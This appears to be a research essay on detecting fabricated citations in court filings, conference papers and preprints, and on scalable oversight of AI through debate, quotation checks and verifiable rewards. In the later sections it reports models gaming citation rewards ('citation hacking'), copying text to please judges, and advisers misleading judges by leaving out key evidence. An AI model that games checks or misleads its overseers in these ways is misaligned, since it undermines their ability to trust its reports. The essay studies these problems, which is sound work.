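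The filer also needs a chance to produce the source. A copy of the decision settles whether it exists, and a highlighted passage resolves most disputes over a quotation. The order in *Whiting* required copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis, which is reasonable for a lawyer. If the filer has no subscription, the court should accept a copy from any traceable source, or search the paid databases itself before asking the filer for a copy.

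If the filer submits a correction, someone has to check that too. When the court in Daegu asked about the non-existent precedent, the lawyer cited another that did not exist. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

The court should consider a sanction only after that. Elrod quotes an earlier Fifth Circuit decision, which suggests that a warning may be enough for an unintentional first offence if the lawyer has already apologised. This lets judges allow for honest mistakes without excusing people who lie about them.

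### Help for people without lawyers

Self-represented litigants need help before a court considers punishing them. Thomson Reuters' *How courts are responding to AI reliability concerns* quotes Judge Debra McLaughlin, who has noticed that these litigants' filings used to be handwritten with few citations, but now often look professional and cite law that is wrong. Some judges hold extra hearings to explain how to verify a case. That takes time, but it is fairer than sanctioning someone who trusted a chatbot and had never heard of fabricated citations.

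Liu and colleagues found that the guides courts give these litigants, such as New Jersey's from December 2024, don't mention AI. They want the guides to explain the risk and the possible sanctions, and to provide tools for checking citations. A private warning when a litigant files electronically would also help, as long as it explained that a case the check didn't find may still be real and told the litigant where to look for it.

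Self-represented litigants must follow the rules too. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, a Mississippi federal court made one pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. An opponent who has spent money showing that cases were invented has a fair claim to recover some of it, even if the person who cited them meant no harm. Courts can make these costs less common by warning litigants early.

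### Whether court checks let lawyers off

If courts check every brief, lawyers may stop checking their own. The public would then pay for work that clients have already paid lawyers to do, and a lawyer caught with a bad citation could blame the court's software for missing it. The worry is plausible. Several lawyers admitted in August 2026 that their filings for State Farm cited invented cases. One of them, Jacquelene Robinson, said she had mistakenly believed that Irys checked its own citations.

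Courts already do much of this checking by hand. The judges in *Whiting* had to verify every citation in the briefs to decide on a sanction. A judge in Seoul told Lee that going through each cited case now makes judgments slower to write. Software that did the lookups would save courts some of that time, whatever the lawyers did.

The lawyer's duty also covers more than a court is likely to automate soon. Hersh's brief would probably have passed a court's existence check, and she would still have deserved a sanction for the quotations. Courts could rule explicitly that passing the check is no defence.

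Ross Guberman, the founder of BriefCatch, argues that court checks would make lawyers more careful, because they would want to find their errors before the court does. Guberman has a product to sell, but his argument is sound if lawyers face consequences for the errors the court finds. If the filing system simply returned a faulty brief for correction, a careless lawyer could submit unchecked work and let the court find the mistakes.

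A court could treat self-represented litigants and lawyers differently. A self-represented litigant would get a private warning and time to fix the problem. A lawyer would get the same warning, but the court would also record errors that a clerk had confirmed, and a lawyer who kept submitting invented cases would have to explain why.

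## Running checks at journals, conferences and preprint servers

Several large computer science conferences now screen reference lists by machine and reject papers based on the results. Conferences and journals can act on a bad reference with less hesitation than courts can, because a rejection mostly affects the people who wrote the paper. When a court strikes a brief over an invented case, a client who never saw the citation may lose an argument.

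### ICLR 2026

The fullest public account of such a screening comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. Its rules required authors to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for their papers' contents. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, enforced the rules largely by looking for references to publications that do not exist. They did this in four steps:

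1. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search.
2. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers, examined the flagged references.
3. The program chairs checked all the flagged references again by hand.
4. They desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, which means they turned it down without a decision on its merits. The authors could appeal.

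At least three people looked at each flagged paper, which was necessary because the chairs found that the software had "a significant false positive rate". If authors translated the non-English title of a real paper into English, for instance, the software would flag the reference.

Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%. At two minutes each, checking the flagged citations once would take 300 hours, while checking all 700,000 would take more than 23,000 hours.

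The chairs told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, but declined to say how many of those they rejected. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers for violations of every kind, and the chairs say only that fabricated references partly explain the high number. Even if all 779 had been rejected for their references, more than 200 flagged manuscripts would not have been rejected, either because a person cleared them or because the authors withdrew them.

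### ACL and EMNLP

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran its automated check much later in the process. Reviewers for its 2026 conference had already noticed many non-existent references, which led to desk rejections. The chairs then checked the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 that still cited non-existent literature. ACL explains that the chairs could use an automated system because these papers no longer had to stay anonymous. Senior members of the committee confirmed each flag by hand.

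The chairs rejected all of these papers, though they acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. They treat an invented reference as a violation whether a person or a language model wrote it, and their statement doesn't mention appeals. After meeting with ACL's executive, they added that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

Checking only accepted papers meant fewer references to look up, but it wasted reviewers' work on papers that were then rejected. Their authors would also have lost less if they had heard about the problem months earlier.

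ACL had reason to expect fabricated citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers at ACL conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at EMNLP 2025, a sister conference on language technology, which had accepted more than 100 of them.

For 2026, EMNLP arranged for GPTZero to check every entry in every submitted bibliography and for senior committee members to verify the flags. GPTZero warned that any unverifiable reference could lead to a desk rejection and make all the paper's authors ineligible to submit in 2026 and 2027.

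The results came out on 28 August. According to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a Chinese-language post by a company that sells its own reference checker, EMNLP desk-rejected 258 submissions with 1,166 authors. A paper failed if it met either of two conditions:

- at least one reference had a title that does not exist
- at least three references had seriously wrong author lists, with half or more of the authors not matching the real paper.

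The penalties were milder than those in the warning. The authors could not submit the rejected papers to EMNLP 2026, but the conference recommended further restrictions in 2027 only for 35 people with more than one rejected paper. It also referred the cases to ACL's publication ethics committee.

EMNLP's rule is clearer than the warning that preceded it. A real but obscure report could count as "unverifiable", the warning's term, whereas the rule depends on whether the title exists. The rule also allows some carelessness, since a paper could cite two real works with entirely invented authors and still pass.

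The rejected papers averaged between four and five authors, many of whom probably never worked on the reference list. Holding all of them responsible gives co-authors a reason to check it, but a student can then lose a publication because of a colleague's mistake. EACL, the association's European conference, has adopted the same arrangement with GPTZero for 2027 and may exclude authors for two years.

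### GPTZero's audit of NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero won some of this work by publishing audits of conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, January 2026) listed 100 fabricated citations that a person had confirmed. The post gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another.

A single paper accounts for 13 of the 100 entries. Some entries are obviously wrong. One names its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another has an arXiv number that ends in "XXXX". Others are less serious, such as a reference to MuSR, a real paper, that leaves out two authors, adds one and names the wrong conference.

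GPTZero counts the MuSR entry as hallucinated because its definition includes added or dropped authors. It treats misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers as ordinary flaws. The MuSR entry alone would not have led to the paper's rejection under EMNLP's rule.

AutoSciDACT, one of the listed papers, contained a false entry for a paper called "Mineclip" by Mehdi Azabou and others. AutoSciDACT's authors replied that they had meant to cite "Mine your own view", which also has Azabou as first author but has different co-authors and a different arXiv number. The citation was wrong, but there was a real source behind it, as anyone could confirm within a minute.

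*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the NeurIPS board's reply. The board said it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. It argued that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference.

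NeurIPS (2026) set firmer rules in its main-track handbook for the following conference, which makes authors responsible for every reference and treats hallucinated citations as a violation of the code of conduct. NeurIPS does not seem to have announced a systematic check of main-track references like those at ICLR and EMNLP.

GPTZero profits when its audits alarm a conference. Goldman reports that ICLR hired the company to check future submissions after GPTZero scanned papers under review there. The audits were still useful because the company published each entry for others to inspect. But GPTZero's measured precision has varied widely, so a conference that buys the tool should measure the error rate on its own submissions.

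### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv has moderators but no peer review, so it has fewer people to confirm flags. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model will face a one-year ban. Tay notes that the announcement was a thread on X, not a formal page on arXiv's site, although Dietterich also explained the policy to *Nature*.

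A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model generated (text reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and a chatbot's remarks left in the manuscript. He reasons that if the authors skipped this check, arXiv "can't trust anything in the paper". After the one-year ban, the authors may post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted.

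That last condition could hurt authors more than the ban, because the announcement gives no end date for it and preprint servers are mainly used to share work before peer review. There are some safeguards. A moderator has to flag the violation, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report.

The demand for incontrovertible evidence excludes much of the evidence that automated checks produce, including failed lookups and statistical estimates like Zhao and colleagues'. arXiv's wording also requires evidence that a language model was involved. An author could dispute that by blaming a faulty reference manager, much as the lawyer in *State v. Smith* denied using AI to write her brief. ACL avoided this problem by making the origin of the reference irrelevant.

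Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. A copy of Dietterich's thread on Hacker News suggests that arXiv runs a standard detector of AI-written text to find papers that need scrutiny. Dietterich conceded that the process could be biased and invited researchers to study it.

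Two papers with the same invented reference may therefore be treated differently because of their prose. Researchers who use a chatbot to polish their English could attract more scrutiny than those who don't need one. Looking up the references in every submission would be fairer, although someone would have to review any that were flagged.

### Screening at journals

Journals receive papers throughout the year, so an editor can check each one as it arrives. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses the plagiarism detector iThenticate to compare each reference with published bibliographies. A real reference has often appeared in other papers, so an odd or partial match is suspicious, and Johnston checks those by hand.

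The publisher Frontiers built its own AI tool, which flags possible reference problems, such as citations of retracted or irrelevant work, in about 5% of manuscripts. Frontiers says some of these flags turn out to be harmless. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Veracity, a tool from the start-up Grounded AI. Crossref seems to contribute mainly the open records that such tools search.

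*Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI also ran Veracity on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Sixty-five had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from the 65 that more than 110,000 publications that year were affected. The true number is probably higher, since nobody checked the less suspicious publications by hand.

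Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, says Veracity flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. He takes this as a sign that publishers already catch a large share of them. Another explanation is that careless papers often get rejected for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of preprints with their published versions suggests that journals rarely fix the reference lists of papers they accept.

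Publishers respond to a confirmed fabrication in different ways.

| Publisher or editor | What happens to the submission |
| --- | --- |
| Springer Nature | It withdraws the paper from consideration |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | They may reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | It may ask the author to clarify minor issues |
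| Johnston | She rejects it and does not allow resubmission |

Johnston's journal belongs to Taylor & Francis, so an author's fate can depend on the editor as much as on the publisher's policy.

According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars who had been falsely cited, including Sarah Richardson. Few other editors seem to do this. It is a courtesy, but it could also serve as a check, because a scholar can confirm more reliably than any index whether they wrote a particular paper.

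### Why an AI-text score is harder to answer

An author can answer a mistaken citation flag by sending the source. An AI-text score is an estimate of how somebody wrote a passage, and usually only the author has evidence about that.

NeurIPS's 2026 position-paper track, which publishes arguments instead of experiments, required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. To enforce this, NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram divides a paper into short passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75%. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged.

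With the default passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored at least 90%. The chairs worried that a little AI text could get a long passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. The share fell to 12.7%. The chairs then sorted the papers by score and other evidence.

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected without appeal |
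| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or another desk-rejected paper | 79 | Rejected without appeal |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors showed that they had complied |

The chairs therefore rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, with no ordinary right of appeal. Some would have qualified for an appeal on their score alone, but lost that right because a co-author had another rejected paper.

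The 123 other groups of authors had until 15 June to submit evidence. The chairs asked for an online version history with a draft from before any AI editing, a draft from just after it, and the final paper. The authors also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence, but authors who don't keep old drafts might have none.

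NeurIPS tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more. Telling forbidden AI writing from permitted AI editing is harder, and the chairs tested this on only ten passages. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but for any one kind of edit, ten passages without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The risk of wrongly flagging a whole paper is lower, since most of its passages have to be flagged, though errors on passages by the same author are unlikely to be independent.

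The chairs concede that they often can't distinguish people who use AI extensively but responsibly from those who break the rule. They argue that authors should bear the burden of proof because reviewers don't have time to investigate each case. This is a fair point about workload but a weaker justification for denying an appeal. A reference check could not have enforced the rule, since a paper written entirely by AI can have perfect references.

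ICLR was more cautious with text detectors than with reference checks, where a confirmed fabrication was enough to reject a paper. In an earlier post, it had threatened to desk-reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it. In practice, the chairs told area chairs which submissions contained a high proportion of AI text. For reviews, they passed on only those that two detectors both classed as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated the result as one sign of quality among others.

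### Whether one fabricated reference should sink a paper

Jessica responded sharply to the NeurIPS board's reply in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She argues that conferences should treat a hallucinated reference like a hallucinated experimental result. She counts a reference as hallucinated if it is so garbled that a reader can't identify the source in a reasonable time. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so an invented source is invented evidence. In her view, neither the number of such references nor the soundness of the rest of the paper matters.

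She also infers from the error that the authors either don't know that language models invent references, which is hard to believe of machine-learning researchers, or didn't make getting the facts right a priority. She cares less about whether NeurIPS corrects or retracts the 2025 papers than about whether it signals that it won't tolerate such errors in future.

One of her own examples supports the other side. Shortly before a deadline, a friend gave a language model a complete and correct list of references to reformat, and the model added a non-existent paper that listed the friend as an author. Nobody compared the final list with the original, which was careless, but the friend had started with real sources, and no claim in the friend's paper relied on the invented one.

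A commenter, apparently Gelman, recalls that a copy editor once introduced a major error into the second sentence of one of his most influential papers. He suggests that software propose changes for the author to accept one at a time, instead of returning a new version of the text.

The disagreement depends partly on how often papers with a fabricated reference have other serious faults, which nobody seems to have measured. Springer Nature's research-integrity director, Chris Graf, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often than not reflect broader problems with a paper. In some cases, though, authors have documented an innocent cause, such as a translation tool, and the publisher has corrected the paper. An audit could settle the question by comparing the data and code of affected papers with those of similar papers without fabricated references.

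The seriousness of an invented reference also depends on how it is used. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, propose treating citations of non-existent work as misconduct when the references serve as data, as in a literature review. An invented study in a review of 30 trials could change its conclusion. One commenter on Gelman's blog would judge an invented source for the statement that depression is common less harshly, because it changes nothing. Hosseini would still require a public correction.

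The *International Dental Journal* corrected the false reference to Guillaume Cabanac's work in March, after a co-author explained that the reference came from a language model's suggestion and did not affect the paper's conclusions. Cabanac, who compares a paper with hallucinated citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts", favours a stricter approach. He wants publishers to issue a prompt expression of concern, then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

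Penalties also deter carelessness, whatever a bad reference implies about the rest of the paper. Their severity should depend on how likely authors are to be caught. EMNLP checks every reference, so an author who invents a title can expect to have the paper rejected, which is probably enough of a deterrent. arXiv seems to examine only some papers closely and relies on a harsher penalty for the few authors it catches. For journals, rejection with the option to resubmit seems a reasonable default, with bans reserved for authors who repeatedly submit bad references or lie about them.

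### Spinellis's proposal

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis thinks the argument over penalties misses a larger problem. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (2026), he first describes a technical remedy in which authors would embed each reference's DOI and registered details in the PDF in machine-readable form. A venue could then compare those details with the DOI registry's record without extracting anything from the printed text. A second test would compare the printed reference with the embedded details, in case an AI system had copied the record correctly but garbled the printed version.

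This would remove many of the extraction errors that make real references look fabricated. But it works only for sources with a DOI, so machine-learning conferences, which have some of the most visible problems with fabricated references, would still have to check many entries in other ways.

Spinellis doubts that the remedy is worth pursuing. He thinks many references are there for show, and quotes a colleague who called hallucinated ones "very much typos". A long bibliography used to be evidence that the author had studied the field, but anyone can now generate one. He proposes that venues ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim, and cites as a precedent Einstein's 31-page paper on special relativity, which has none. He would also replace the usual survey of related work with an archived AI-assisted literature search, including the queries and the papers found.

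Ordinary papers mostly make small additions to other people's work and should credit it, so Einstein's example is a poor guide for them. An archived search could also become a formality that nobody reads. But shorter reference lists would make it more practical for reviewers to read the sources and judge whether they support the claims.

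## When a machine check can stand in for human review

Spinellis proposes fewer references and closer reading, but this works only while people can keep up with the reading. Research on scalable oversight begins with situations where there is too much for people to check themselves.

### The oversight problem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how a person can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can judge others that they can't demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for people to notice.

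"AI safety via debate" proposes a debate between two AI systems for tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper says researchers would have to test for each kind of task.

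One example shows how a debate can reduce a huge claim to one small enough for the judge to check. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge can't count, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If she is lying about the total, she must be lying about one of the halves, and Bob points out which. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

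A debate also needs some fact that neither side can fake. Two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. In the paper's one experiment, the systems argued about a handwritten digit by revealing some of its pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested human oversight of a chatbot using a design called sandwiching, in which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. In one task, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, with help from an unreliable chatbot. Across two tasks, people with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The instructions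 suggested that participants check quotations by hand, by asking the chatbot for one and then searching the story to make sure it was real.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) automated that step. Two models that had read a story debated a question about it before a judge who had not read it, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In a separate test with a language model as judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue and was highest when they could only quote. Much of the benefit of debate here may therefore have come from the quoted parts of the story.

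*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, outlines how debate could support a structured argument that an AI system is safe. Other recent work is more doubtful, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The debaters' instructions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) fix the evidence, citations and conclusion, and vary only the style of the argument. A citation checker would give every version the same result, even if the style swayed the judge.

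### Five conditions for a mechanical check

A citation checker tests one small claim rather than a whole document, as the judge does in the last round of the prime-number debate. It checks that claim against a record the AI did not write.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model with such a check built in. GopherCite answers a question and adds a quotation from a web page. While it is quoting, the software lets it produce only text that occurs in the source, so it can't misquote. People judged whether the quotation supported the answer.

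The mechanical part of citation checking can replace a person's work if five conditions hold. Checking that a source exists meets the first four better than checking that the source supports the claim, but it meets the fifth less well.

| Condition | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is discrete | Yes | Often, but some claims rest on several sources |
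| An independent record exists | Yes, with gaps | Yes, if the checker can get the full text |
| Checking costs less than producing | Yes, by machine | Often not, if a person has to read the source |
| The accused can see and answer the result | Yes, by producing the source | Partly, since people can read a passage differently |
| Passing tracks what the reader cares about | Weakly | Better, though the source may be wrong |

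Menick and colleagues give examples of claims that fail the first condition. A writer would need to list every president's occupation to support "No US President was ever an AI researcher". No short quotation could establish that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

Whether the second condition is met depends on who wrote the record. A publisher's entry in a DOI registry is independent of the paper that cites it, but a Google Scholar entry created from an invented reference is not. GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google Search returned, so it could quote an unreliable source exactly.

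The fourth condition protects authors, and it also improves the checker, because a wrongly accused author has every reason to find the missing source.

### The asymmetry of verification

The third condition has become a general argument about AI. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that many tasks are much easier to verify than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

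Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks how good the answer is, and answers can be ranked by quality. The list covers what an AI can learn from, so it omits two things a court needs, an independent record and a chance for the accused person to reply.

People can also create the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests for a program. Legal databases and DOI registries do the same for citations. They took decades to compile, but each lookup now takes almost no effort.

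*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable if checking its answer is far easier than producing one. Many tasks don't meet that test. Wei concedes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. In an invented example from Above the Law (2026), AI cuts a lawyer's research from six hours to 30 minutes, but checking and correcting the citations takes ten hours.

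Critics also object that the asymmetry can reverse when the producer is an adversary. A checker has to work on every input the producer might choose, while the producer needs only one bad answer that passes. Somebody also has to decide what to test, and two engineers would probably write different tests for the same program. Conferences, for example, disagree about whether a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors counts as a fabrication.

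### A clerk with 1,000 filings

Whether a checker saves a court any time depends mostly on its false flags. No published study seems to have measured how long a clerk spends on each flag, so the figures below are assumptions:

- 1,000 filings have 20 case citations each, and 1% of the 20,000 citations are bad.
- The clerk takes two minutes to look up a citation by hand.
- Running the checker and opening its report takes one minute per filing.
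- Settling a flag takes ten minutes, because the clerk has to search elsewhere for a case that the checker's database lacks.
- The checker flags 95% of the bad citations.

Without a checker, the clerk spends 667 hours on lookups.

| False-positive rate | Flags | Clerk's hours | Compared with no checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 388 | 81 | 585 hours saved |
| 5% | 1,180 | 213 | 453 hours saved |
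| 20% | 4,150 | 708 | 42 hours lost |
| 40% | 8,110 | 1,368 | 702 hours lost |

The checker saves nothing once the share of citations it flags reaches

(m − c) / f

where m is the time to look up a citation by hand, c is the time per citation spent running the checker, and f is the time to settle a flag. Here that is (2 − 0.05) / 10, or 19.5% of citations, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of just under 19%. Machine time hardly matters, since the program that Sakai and colleagues wrote would take about two hours to check 1,000 scientific papers.

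The time saved depends heavily on the ten minutes per flag. A clerk with Westlaw could probably settle most flags in two minutes, in which case even the checker with a 40% false-positive rate would save 380 hours. A court could therefore use a free checker to flag citations and a paid database to review them.

The calculation also changes if the clerk wants to know whether each case supports the point. At the 17 minutes per citation assumed earlier for finding and reading a case, checking all 20,000 by hand would take 5,667 hours. The results that Liu and colleagues report for their GPT-5 agent imply a false-positive rate of roughly 37%, if each false flag concerned a different citation. At that rate, the clerk would spend about 2,140 hours reading the flagged cases. The clerk would save a lot of time despite the poor false-positive rate, but about 31 of the 200 bad citations would go unread.

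Even an accurate checker saves no time in a court where nobody looked up the citations before. With a 5% false-positive rate, it adds 213 hours of work and finds 190 bad citations, or about 67 minutes of work for each one. If only 0.1% of citations were bad, finding each one would take almost ten hours.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because the sanctions they risk by skipping the check now outweigh the time it takes. That is probably true of many lawyers, but the hundreds of decisions about lawyers in Charlotin's database show that the threat of sanctions doesn't deter all of them.

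### Using the check to train or steer a model

A developer can also build the check into the system that writes the text. *GANDR* (2026) describes a pair of AI agents that produce a legal answer and a verification of each claim in it. Its developers argue that a score added afterwards is not enough and that "verifiability has to be built into the system". On 185 legal questions, the pair did significantly better than every other system tested with the same underlying model.

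Training goes further. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, includes an existence check in the reward:

R = (cited sources that exist in the store of retrieved text) / (all cited sources)

A second part of the reward measures whether claims are supported. A language model gives each cited claim a score of 1 if the source fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim with no citation gets 1 if the model classifies it as needing none, and 0 otherwise.

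The two parts target different faults. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for research agents test whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the cited web address exists. It cites support scores from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

Rewarding search agents for correct citations seems to help. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) notes that agents rewarded only for a correct final answer often learn shortcuts and invent facts. Its method breaks each question into single facts and adds a reward for supporting them with correct citations that link up to the answer. Agents trained with both rewards consistently beat agents trained on final answers alone and took fewer shortcuts.

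Training against an automated check rewards whatever scores well, including ways of passing the check that don't improve the answer. An agent can cite every document it has retrieved, so that at least one of them supports each claim. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and uses a language model to penalise irrelevant citations.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the instructions describe a fully supported claim as "almost identical" to the source text. A model could score well by copying sentences, while a sound conclusion drawn from two sources might lose marks. Content makes up 60% of the citation reward and structure 40%. If the structure score works like the existence check in *DR Tulu*, an answer whose sources all exist but support none of its claims would still earn 0.4 out of 1.

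GopherCite can give an answer that is supported by its quoted source but false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models. The version they tested wrote 16 answers to each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences rated highest. Human raters judged 59.3% of the selected answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

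The group partly blames the format for this, because a true answer has nothing to quote if no web page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Gopher, the model they built GopherCite from, answered 31.0% of the questions truthfully without citing anything, compared with 22.4% for GopherCite. However, GopherCite's answers were more often informative, and the questions are deliberately awkward. On ordinary factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported.

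A model can also mislead with quotations that are all genuine. In part of Khan and colleagues' experiment, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong, and the judge could ask it questions. Human judges chose wrongly in 22% of these sessions, compared with 12% of debates. In about three-quarters of the wrong decisions, the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal the key evidence against its answer.

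The group then selected for arguments that a model of the judge found more persuasive. With a language model judging, the judge's accuracy fell with one adviser and rose with two debaters. The quotation check was the same in both cases, but in a debate the opponent had a reason to quote the passage that the other side left out. Menick and colleagues had suggested such an opponent as a remedy for cherry-picked evidence. It is only a partial remedy, since in two-thirds of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly.

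When a developer trains a model to score well on a checker, the scores will probably improve more than the answers do. Measuring the real improvement requires a different test, preferably one in which people read some of the sources.

### Whether checkable claims make AI output governable

The argument for requiring checkable claims is that a supervisor can enforce the requirement. A court can demand a source for every legal proposition and strike those without one, even though it can't inspect a model for honesty. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents of all kinds will come with a checklist of properties that AI models have verified, much as programmers already run tests on AI-written code.

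The argument against such checks is that they cover the easy part of the work and make the rest seem more reliable than it is. Cunningham's own sample checklist, for example, has entries for accurate claims, logical consistency, a novel central idea and readable writing. A program can compare some factual claims with a record, but whether an idea is novel is largely a model's opinion, and both would get the same tick.

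Readers may well give a "verified" mark too much weight. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 first-hand descriptions on Reddit of using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. Most of the descriptions did not mention any verification, though some people may have checked without saying so. The paper concludes that people acted on advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Citations help make advice sound like a lawyer's, and a "verified" mark would add to that effect.

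Legaltech Hub's *AI Writes the Brief, AI Checks the Brief. What Could Go Wrong?* objects that law firms now buy verification as a product to show judges, although its failure rate is nearly impossible to measure. A missed error is usually discovered only if someone else happens to notice it.

That is a strong objection to the label but a weaker one to the requirement. If every claim points to a passage, a supervisor can draw a random sample of the claims that passed and read the sources. If the sources support all 50 claims in a sample, the supervisor can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the claims that passed are unsupported. At 17 minutes per claim, the reading takes about 14 hours, whether the sample comes from 1,000 claims or a million.

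## Where the method has been tried: software, proofs, medicine and research reports

A supervisor doesn't need to sample claims if a program can fully check every one. Programs can now come close to this in mathematics. A lookup can verify fewer claims in software, and fewer still in medicine and general research, where a person or machine has to judge what a source means.

### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user writes a theorem as a precise statement, then writes code that derives it from axioms and previously proved theorems. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

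On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Human experts vet Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of mathematics.

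The certificate answers four questions from a post on a blog about Lean, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
- Is the proof valid?

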